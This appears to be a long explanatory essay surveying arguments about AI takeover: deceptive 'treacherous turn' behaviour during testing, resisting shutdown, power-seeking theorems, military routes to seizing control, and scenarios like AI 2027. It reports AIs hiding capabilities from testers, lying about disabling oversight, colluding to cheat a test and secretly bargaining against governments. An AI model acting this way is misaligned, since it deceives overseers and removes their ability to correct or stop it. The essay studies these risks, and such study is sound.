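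John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism. Some atheists argue that much suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to discern God's purposes, so suffering that seems pointless is no evidence that it is. Danaher says Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude an AI is safe because it seems safe, since its plans could extend further ahead than we can follow.

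Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. Someone who accepted it and found an injured child in the woods could not be confident that helping is right, because the suffering might serve some unknown good. Danaher sees a similar problem in the treacherous turn. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then one may already be doing so, and he mentions Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing system, as possible examples. He suggests that either this is absurd and Bostrom should revise the idea, or Bostrom is right about how a superintelligence would behave and there is even more reason for caution in building one.

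One reply is to calculate how much a good result should change our minds. Suppose a safe AI always passes a test and an unsafe one passes with probability q. A pass then multiplies the odds that the AI is safe by 1/q. If q is one half, the odds double, and ten independent passes multiply them by about a thousand. If q is 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Bostrom argues that q approaches 1 for AIs that understand they are being tested and can plan around it. Watson could do neither, so its good behaviour remained good evidence. Repeated tests help less as AIs become more capable, because an AI that recognised the first test would probably recognise the other nine.

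This also answers Danaher's comparison with David Hume, who pointed out that past sunrises do not logically guarantee another. An AI that will be released if it passes its tests can gain by misleading its testers, much as a job applicant can gain by misleading an employer. Sunrises involve no such incentive. People can discount what applicants say about themselves without becoming sceptical about everything.

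The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks such an AI would reveal its intentions early. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the idea, quotes his 2016 argument that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. If he is right, badly behaved AIs will slip up while they are still weak. Experiments give him some support, since researchers caught the models that lied about disabling oversight. But models can now often tell when they are being tested, which is the main skill a treacherous turn requires, and they acquired it well before superintelligence. An AI may also not need to lie much, since it could simply do what its trainers reward until the situation changes.

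Developers could also examine the AI's code and internal processing for evidence. Bostrom expects a sufficiently smart AI to anticipate this and disguise its thinking. That would be considerably harder than behaving well, so inspection should remain informative for longer than ordinary tests, though perhaps not indefinitely.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the assumption that the first superintelligence would have no equals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools to help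 it build better ones and gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968. A few years later, Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have advanced faster than the rest of the world, but for a reason that might not apply to AI. If a team creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, inventions that make it 50 percent more productive speed up its overall progress by only half a percent, because everything else still arrives from outside at the old speed. A project that did all its own work would speed up by the full 50 percent and could use that gain to find the next improvement.

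In the post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky applied this to molecular nanotechnology. A software company has to buy chips and electricity from others. A molecular factory could use atoms from its surroundings and build its own solar cells, so it would have "swallowed" its supply chain. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let anyone take over the world, because they would still need chip factories, but that a future nanofactory with a library of designs might.

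Yudkowsky concedes in the post that a country with self-copying machines would still have to design weapons and get them to work, and that a week's lead might be too short for that. Self-replication can also develop gradually. A machine that makes 90 percent of itself still needs someone to supply the rest, and rivals could reach 90 percent at about the same time. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology might arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

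He worried more about what happens when research, too, is done inside computers. In his example, one team starts running copies of human minds on computers, at ten thousand times human speed, a day before its rival. In an hour the copies do about a year's work, which they use to make themselves ten times faster. In the next hour they do more than ten years' work, so the rival may never catch up.

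Hanson replied the same day with "Dreams of Autarky", taken from an essay he wrote in 1999. Autarky means self-sufficiency, and Hanson thinks futurists expect far too much of it, perhaps because humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. For example, people imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, although colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier and hardly anyone wants to build them. Hanson grants that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but says that small groups that trade are too, and that they remain far ahead because they can draw on the work of the whole world.

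The two then argued about automation, which Yudkowsky expected to increase gradually until some systems needed no human operators. Hanson answered that an automated factory need not be self-sufficient, since each group could automate its own speciality and ship parts to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers seldom send hard calculations to distant specialised processors, although sending information costs almost nothing. His example is fair for computing but is weaker evidence about manufacturing, since a computer that does its own calculations still contains parts from many countries.

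Hanson has continued to doubt what he calls a local explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his later description of it, in which a small team with resources "tiny on a global scale" finds one big innovation in AI software and grows rapidly from there. The discussion that Grace hosted included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget might need to become 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. One reader objected that the team could aim at a smaller target, such as the world's armies, or steal what others produced. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

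Hanson also expects people to have time to react. He has suggested that the transition to an economy run by AI might last roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal problems with the AI's goals. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that Hanson gives no clear reason why trends from earlier economic transitions should predict this one. His confidence in testing also depends on the AI not hiding its goals from the testers.

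### Close competitors and better algorithms

AI development up to 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture than the UberTool scenario. Several companies have models of similar ability, and none is far ahead. Ideas spread between these companies, which rely on many of the same chip suppliers. In 2008, Hanson listed leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on other firms' inputs among the things that keep competitors close together.

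Rapid progress in algorithms gives Yudkowsky's side some support. A company can run a better algorithm on computers it already owns, without waiting for new chips or factories. If AIs find most of the improvements, the company will depend less on outsiders for research and come closer to doing all its own work. But it will still need computers for experiments, and rivals may copy its algorithms or discover them independently.

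Today's close race is weaker evidence against a decisive lead than it may seem. Grace observed that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. People who expect a decisive lead and people who doubt it should therefore both expect a close race at this stage. A better test is whether the leader's margin grows as AI does more of the research, especially if a company keeps its best model for its own use, though outsiders might find that margin hard to measure.

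Even a close race may not protect people. The usual argument that it would is that other projects and AIs will always be only slightly weaker than the leader and will form coalitions against it. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out this argument in order to dispute it. Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in a comment on his nanotechnology post, where he suggested that several misaligned AIs that advanced together might trade, reach a compromise and take over jointly, with no regard for humanity. They would need only a joint advantage over humanity, even if none had a decisive advantage over the others.

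## Scenarios without nanotechnology, and the military objections to them

AIs that act together might also make up in numbers for what each lacks in intelligence. Several writers have built takeover scenarios on this idea in which the AIs don't need to invent a molecular assembler.

Scenarios without nanotechnology avoid the dispute over whether it is possible. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that secretly rules a country through human puppets while it builds robots to operate the machinery that people already use. Robots are much larger than the diamondoid bacteria of nanotechnology scenarios and take longer to make, so this takeover would be slower and harder to conceal. The country would be most vulnerable to outside attack while the AI was building the robots, and the delay could let other AIs take over other countries.

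### Winning by numbers

The best-known argument of this kind is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, but nothing more. The danger comes from how many copies of it could exist.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI might need, and chose values that would fit its arrival in about 2036. He measured computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. The computing that went into training could therefore run a single copy for

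10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies would not sleep, so each could work about four times the hours of a full-time employee. They could also earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

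The figure of 300 million is very sensitive to its inputs. If human-level AI took a thousand times less computing power to train but the same amount to run, the first population would be about 300,000, closer to the size of a large company than a large country. But a system that took less computing power to train would probably take less to run as well, which would raise the number again. Whatever the exact figures, anyone with enough computing power to train such an AI would also have enough to run a great many copies of it.

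Karnofsky accepts that the AIs' task would be harder because people could still switch off the servers. The AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories safely. A human ally might acquire it and be its owner on paper, giving the authorities no obvious reason to look inside. Or the AIs might use a company's servers while appearing to work hard for it. In time the headquarters might have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

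Keeping AI to a small share of the world's computers would not necessarily help. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI with a few human allies could rent the idle machines to run copies of itself, and outsiders might mistake the operation for a new trading firm.

All this assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. Karnofsky says so openly, because he is asking only whether they would win. That would be a lot to assume about 300 million people, but copies of one AI may be more alike. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would end up deciding almost everything. There is also now some evidence of unplanned cooperation. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised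 me*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to work together that summer, though only to cheat on a test.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the AIs to a population on the verge of revolution, where most would-be rebels avoid isolated, doomed attacks and behave until they see a chance to win together. The change from peace to fighting can then be quick.

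### The story of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), people build a headquarters for the AIs, so the AIs do not need a secret one. At the start, an American company uses its AIs to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its best models, and the two countries start to race. The AIs take over more and more of the research until the company's staff can barely follow it. Then the staff find signs that the newest model is misaligned.

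The scenario has two endings. In one, the company slows down. In the other, it keeps going, and the misaligned AI designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to people. The successor is extremely useful, and officials come to trust its advice. The United States and China both let AI run robot factories and weapons, each because the other is doing so. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal without telling their governments. By about 2030, the robots can run the economy without human help, and the AIs kill the people they no longer need.

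Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research before they automate other work, so most people would still be doing their usual jobs when the first superintelligence appeared. At first, it would act on the physical world through human workers. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes companies paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. A superintelligence would direct them through their phones, so even people who knew nothing about construction could do the job. The factories there would make mining robots, vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoid robots.

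Much of this could happen in the open. Robots are useful for making money, repairing roads and winning wars, so a loyal AI and a misaligned one would request much the same factories, and an official could not tell from the requests which AI had written them. Unlike Sable, which also had to hide its workforce, the AI in this story has to hide only its aims.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the story is masterful as vivid writing but "dead on arrival" as scientific analysis. He complains that it contains no serious analysis of alternatives and that each passage is less likely than the last to come true on schedule. The story's second ending only partly addresses this criticism, since it changes one decision and leaves the earlier events as they were. AI agents have become far more capable since Marcus wrote, which makes the early part of the story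 more believable, but the later part, about factories and armies, remains untested.

### Armies that cannot do without AI

Armies may give AI so much control because they need it to keep up with opponents who use it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to find and repair them in time. Cotra expects something similar in war, until every country depends completely on AI to protect it from everyone else's AI-run forces.

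Developers will probably train these systems in similar ways, so their mistakes may be similar too. If rival armies' AIs were all misaligned, they could strike the kind of bargain with each other that Yudkowsky raised in his debate with Hanson, and a country would be no safer for having its own AI.

Cotra also describes a version in which the AI does what its makers want. If one company got far enough ahead, its AI might be the only effective defence against that same AI. If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, a government that used it would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. To prevent this, Cotra suggests laws requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. One reader thought the government would be more likely to take over such a company, which would concentrate power in the government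 instead.

Complete dependence may be a long way off. In a post on stages of automation for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it going without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when it would do better without any people, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a good program. In Cotra's account, every country relies on a fully automated military only once AI has reached supremacy in making everything it runs on, including chips and power plants. She thinks a takeover would be trivial by then. Today's armies have not reached even adequacy, because they could do almost nothing without soldiers.

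### Three routes past an army

In October 2026, Steckler published an analysis of why armies are unlikely to get that far. He was responding in part to what Cotra had written about the OpenAI agents. In her post on the attack, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Steckler also took the incident seriously, but he thinks getting from hacking to military power is much harder than her comparison implies.

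He grants for the sake of argument that the AI wants power, and sees three ways for it to deal with an army.

- It could seize existing weapons, most plausibly drones and other systems that the military had already handed over to AI.
- It could build its own weapons, either in automated factories or by persuading enough people to make them.
- It could get armies to stand down, by persuading or threatening their leaders, or by controlling something so dangerous that fighting back seemed too great a risk. Steckler's example is the American nuclear arsenal.

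Steckler's most detailed evidence concerns existing weapons. The United States has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces. Most of this equipment is under physical guard, needs a crew and has no connection to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid. Most drones that now use AI still have human pilots and need people to switch them on or launch them from a catapult.

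An AI trying to seize this army would have to wait for the army to replace most of its equipment, and Steckler gives examples of how long that can take. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The system that controls the country's nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it decades later.

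These examples show an army that had no urgent need to move quickly. Armies that are losing people every day move faster, and Kokotajlo points out that Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, compared with perhaps a few hundred when the war began. Equipment that is hard to hack may also be easy to disable by cutting off its supplies. A helicopter with no internet connection still needs fuel and spare parts, which an army orders by computer. This would not give an AI any helicopters of its own, though, and soldiers would notice when the parts stopped coming.

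### What the wars of 2026 suggest

Pilots are already becoming less necessary. On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without operator control. One exploded near three people running for shelter and killed them. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls the attack the first reported case of autonomous weapons killing civilians. The drones had learned to look for fuel canisters, and people had built and launched them, so they were far from being an army that an AI could command. But an AI could seize drones more easily if they no longer needed pilots.

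AI may be entering headquarters faster than it is entering vehicles. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, through a platform made by Palantir. This matters for Steckler's argument because a tank with a crew still goes where it is ordered, so an AI that shaped the information behind the orders could influence the tank without being able to drive it.

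Many people hope that a human who makes the final decision will catch such problems. Their usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's report of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that having a human involved does not remove the dangers. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt one warning system, but an officer who got every map, message and intelligence report from the same AI would have much less to check them against. Steckler's inventory of crewed equipment is therefore better evidence against a takeover by hacking than against one by deception.

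The war also gives reason to doubt that better planning is enough to win. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, writes that air power failed against Iran even with help from AI. That AI was well below superintelligence and under human command, but a superintelligent AI trying to force people to submit would face the same difficulty, because they may not give in however well it chooses its targets.

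### Rivalry and gradual dependence

Steckler writes that a takeover would require people careless enough to give AI the power to do it. Kokotajlo thinks careful governments might also give AI that power. He told 80,000 Hours that if China built a robot army and an industry to match, and the United States did not, the United States would lose wars. He compares this to living next to a rival with a nuclear programme, except that strong norms discourage countries from using nuclear weapons and no such norm exists for superintelligence. Each government could therefore end up with an army it did not control, even if every choice it made along the way was sensible.

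Steckler does not believe that this pressure would make the American military suddenly and irreversibly reliant on AI. His examples are good evidence that the change would not be sudden, but weaker evidence that it could be reversed, because the cavalry eventually gave up its horses and nobody expects it to go back to them.

People might also lose control slowly, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed people's participation. That need disappears as machines become better than people at more of the work. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens. People also could not easily use one part of society to protect another. They might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profited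 from replacing them could spend some of the profits on influencing the state.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* makes a related criticism of optimistic stories in which AI never gets control of critical infrastructure. It recommends starting from the world as it is and playing events forward, without adding convenient miracles on humanity's behalf. Slow military bureaucracy is not such a miracle, since it has worked this way for generations, but it delays good and bad changes alike. An army that is slow to adopt AI has not decided to keep it out, and officials are trying to speed up adoption.

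How much the delay helps depends on how fast AI improves. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within a few years, when most military equipment would still have crews and no internet connection. The AI would then have to outbuild the existing armies or frighten them into standing down. If progress took several decades, armies might come to depend on AI completely, but people would also have had decades of incidents to learn from. Steckler relies on this second effect, expecting the world to become more alert to the risks over time. Karnofsky's analogy with revolutions is a reason for doubt, because AIs waiting for a good opportunity would cause few incidents to learn from.

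### How much force would be enough?

RAND's 2025 study of extinction examined the most an AI could do with known threats. Vermeer's account in Scientific American covers three possible means of extinction.

The first was nuclear war. The team concluded that firing all of the more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries would probably leave survivors, because people live in too many places to target directly and the fallout could not ruin all the world's farmland. A pandemic was a more plausible route to extinction, but even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, but the team thought that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable if it got industry to produce huge amounts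 of much stronger greenhouse gases without inspectors noticing.

None of this could happen by accident. Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about the benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, watch more closely for pandemics and invest in AI safety research, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI posed no threat.

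The study says little about takeover, which needs far fewer deaths than extinction. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply, cites the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. But the German army had already invaded and was ready to occupy the country. Rotterdam shows that a conqueror with overwhelming force may need to kill very few people, but an AI would first have to get that force.

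The same reply notes that part of RAND's full report is less reassuring than the article. The team saw a serious risk that an AI might deceive people who have authority over nuclear weapons, or gain control of the weapons itself. RAND did not count this as an extinction risk because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, but survivors would not be a problem for an AI that wanted armies to stand down.

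An AI might also get soldiers to fight on its side. Chin cites as a precedent the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Chin can imagine an AI organising something similar remotely. Crewed equipment would not be an obstacle, because the crews would be taking part. But Chile's generals had rank, personal connections and men who were used to obeying them. An AI would have to recruit such generals or impersonate them convincingly until the fighting was over.

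### The conquistadors as a precedent

The Spanish conquests raised in the debate over Bostrom's decisive lead are an older precedent, and Kokotajlo has added the Portuguese conquests of the same period. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511, with at most a couple of thousand men each time.

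The conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated, but they had better weapons and ships, and more experience of this kind of war. A small group can therefore defeat a far larger one without being superhuman. However, people remember the conquests that succeeded more than those that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of the expedition's members survived.

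Local allies did much of the fighting. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented the Aztecs joined the siege of Tenochtitlan. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters took the Spanish side. These alliances make the conquests weaker examples of a small force defeating a large one, but closer parallels to *AI 2027*. The Tlaxcalans were using the Spanish against an old enemy, with no intention of handing Mexico over to Spain, much as the American and Chinese governments in the story use AI against each other.

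Disease is harder to fit into the analogy. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father as well, which set off the war that Pizarro exploited. The Spanish brought these diseases unintentionally, whereas an AI would have to cause a disaster of its own, as Sable did. The Portuguese succeeded around the Indian Ocean without comparable help from disease, since people there had long lived with the same infections. But they mostly took ports and sea routes, and did not conquer the large states inland.

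The conquests also took longer than their famous dates suggest. *Structural Divergence of the Inca Imperial Network, 1400–1572 CE* (2026) compares Spain's legal claims in Peru with its actual control. The two did not come close to matching until 1569, 37 years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca. The sharpest change came ten years after the capture, in 1542, when new laws gave the Crown more direct oversight of indigenous labour. Spanish control spread slowly through local officials, parishes and tribute registers. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had put on the throne, rebelled and besieged them in Cuzco for months.

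People might therefore have many years to resist an AI after its first major victory. The Incas also had many years to resist Spain, but they never regained their empire. They may have lost any chance of winning long before Spain governed the whole country, and nobody at the time could have said exactly when that happened.

The Spanish also depended on the people they ruled, who grew their food and worked their mines. In principle the Incas could have starved them out, but many people would have had to cooperate, and they were divided and afraid. By contrast, a few workers could cut the power to a data centre.

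## Why an AI would want resources: arguments and theorems

Most of the scenarios assume that an AI built for some ordinary job would want money, computers and territory, though its reasons are harder to see than the conquistadors' reasons for wanting gold and land. The usual justification is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek such resources because they help with almost any purpose.

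### The chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. In a short conference version, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. Omohundro said the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its makers were very careful.

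Steve Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently powerful AI to improve itself, preserve its goals, protect itself, and acquire space, time, energy and matter. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

The argument assumes that the AI pursues its goals consistently, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid such waste only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility, which means scoring every outcome and choosing the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Omohundro thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would look for such inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them.

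Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure that an agent would remove its inconsistencies. Removing them takes effort, and the agent loses little by keeping them if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit them.

### Bostrom's two theses

One of two claims in Bostrom's paper is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

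Bostrom disputes the view that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, he argues, a system might be brilliant at planning but lack whatever faculty such understanding requires. He allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals training is likely to produce.

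The second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal
- goal-content integrity, or keeping its final goals as they are, because a future self with other goals would work towards those instead
- cognitive enhancement, because better thinking leads to better decisions
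- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning what it has into what it wants
- resource acquisition

All five have exceptions. Software that can copy itself need not care what happens to any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent might also change its goals on purpose, for example so that it keeps its promises, if others could check the change and would then make deals with it.

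Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition relies on how little investment expansion could require. A superintelligence with no serious rivals could build one self-replicating space probe and, with no further investment, gradually settle much of the observable universe. Even if it cared only about one small region, it could use resources from elsewhere to build computers to plan with and defences to protect that region. Bostrom adds that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile. His argument therefore applies best to an AI that already has the technology and no serious rivals. An AI at the third link of the chain, which is still trying to get money and computers, has to consider what it would give up for each acquisition and who might notice.

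### Goals with a ceiling

Many jobs have a natural end. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing technology would only delay the delivery.

Bostrom anticipated goals of this kind and thought they might not be enough. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it may use spare resources to check repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI will continue as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

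The costs make a large difference, however. Suppose that an AI can either carry on peacefully or try to take over, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. Let v be the value it expects from carrying on, as a fraction of what it would get by winning, and let p be its chance of winning. The attempt is worthwhile only if

p > v

The paperclip AI is already 99.9 percent sure of having its 32 clips, so v is 0.999 and it would need better than a 99.9 percent chance of winning. If an AI valued every additional paperclip equally and could make a billion times as many by ruling the world, v would be one billionth, and it would only need a chance better than one in a billion.

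A ceiling is thus good protection only if the AI has a substantial chance of losing. It also protects less if people threaten the AI's work. If the paperclip AI expected a 10 percent chance that someone would shut it down before it finished, v would fall to about 0.9.

### A theorem about options

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an AI that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. When AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, no AI was capable of turning the planet into computers. Some researchers think that fears like Minsky's come from treating machines as if they were people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the question mathematically.

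They used a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function, which represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number for how good it is. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward, where the weight given to rewards is multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step into the future.

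Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn from state s onwards under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

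A small example illustrates the result. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it stays in state A forever. If it goes right, it can choose state B, C or D, and stays there forever. It cares only about its long-run average reward.

Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. In six of these, state A gets the highest reward, so going left is best. In the other 18, the highest reward is at B, C or D, so going right is best.

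| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| States the agent can end up in | A | B, C or D |
| Assignments of rewards that favour this choice | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Power, if each reward is a random number from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The last row follows because the highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average.

The result is the same whichever four numbers we start with. Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this. If one choice leads to a set of long-run outcomes that includes a copy of the outcomes the other choice offers, then for any reward function, at least as many of its reshufflings favour the larger set as the smaller one.

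Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, like A. If the agent could instead end up in any of 999 other states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a thousand. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. Running straight into a ghost is a bad idea under most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

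### What the theorem leaves out

The result applies to agents that look ahead. If γ is zero, the agent considers only its next step and would have no general tendency to go either way at the fork.

A state can also offer more power than another and still be the worse choice for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example in which one state has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but going to the less powerful state is best for two-thirds of goals. Similarly, a shopper might choose between a main square, from which three shops are within reach, and a side street that leads directly to two of them. The square offers more options, but it is a detour for anyone who wants one of those two shops.

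Turner and colleagues note that their proof covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and that even superhuman AIs are rarely optimal in complicated settings, but they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. The proof also counts every reshuffling equally, however absurd the resulting goal, whereas developers try to choose good goals. The count also depends on what we treat as a separate outcome. If B, C and D differed only in the colour of the walls, and the agent didn't care about colours, it would have one option on each side.

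The biggest gap in applying these results to takeover is that an agent can keep its options open without taking anything from other people. The agent at the fork, for example, harms nobody by going right. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They write that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers other agents.

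### Useful to have, or worth getting?

Gallow thinks that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that resources would be useful to an AI if it had them, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail. People sometimes reply that the costs would be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes that we know what the AI wants, and we can't assume that if the orthogonality thesis is true.

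To test the second claim, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In a series of choices, he finds that Sia leans towards actions with more predictable results, towards keeping its desires, and towards actions that give it more choices later. The third tendency is close to what happens at the fork.

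Gallow argues that a preference for more choices is different from a preference for survival. Suppose that Sia can either stay safely alive, with no further choices to make, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan begins with the safe option, and all the others begin with roulette. If Sia picks a whole plan in advance, and nothing else favours one plan over another, it will probably play.

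One reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his models includes an action like gathering resources. The reader proposed a world lasting a million steps, where the AI could save resources and later use them to gain more control over events. The reader expected nearly all random goals to favour gathering resources early in such a world. Gallow replied that two tendencies would oppose each other, because more plans begin with gathering power but those plans leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

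The real world is more like the takeover scenarios, where money buys computers and computers allow more thinking, but neither Turner nor Gallow proved what would happen in such a world. The premise of random desires is also doubtful, as Gallow himself says. An AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random, which makes both Turner's count and Gallow's results poorer guides to real AIs.

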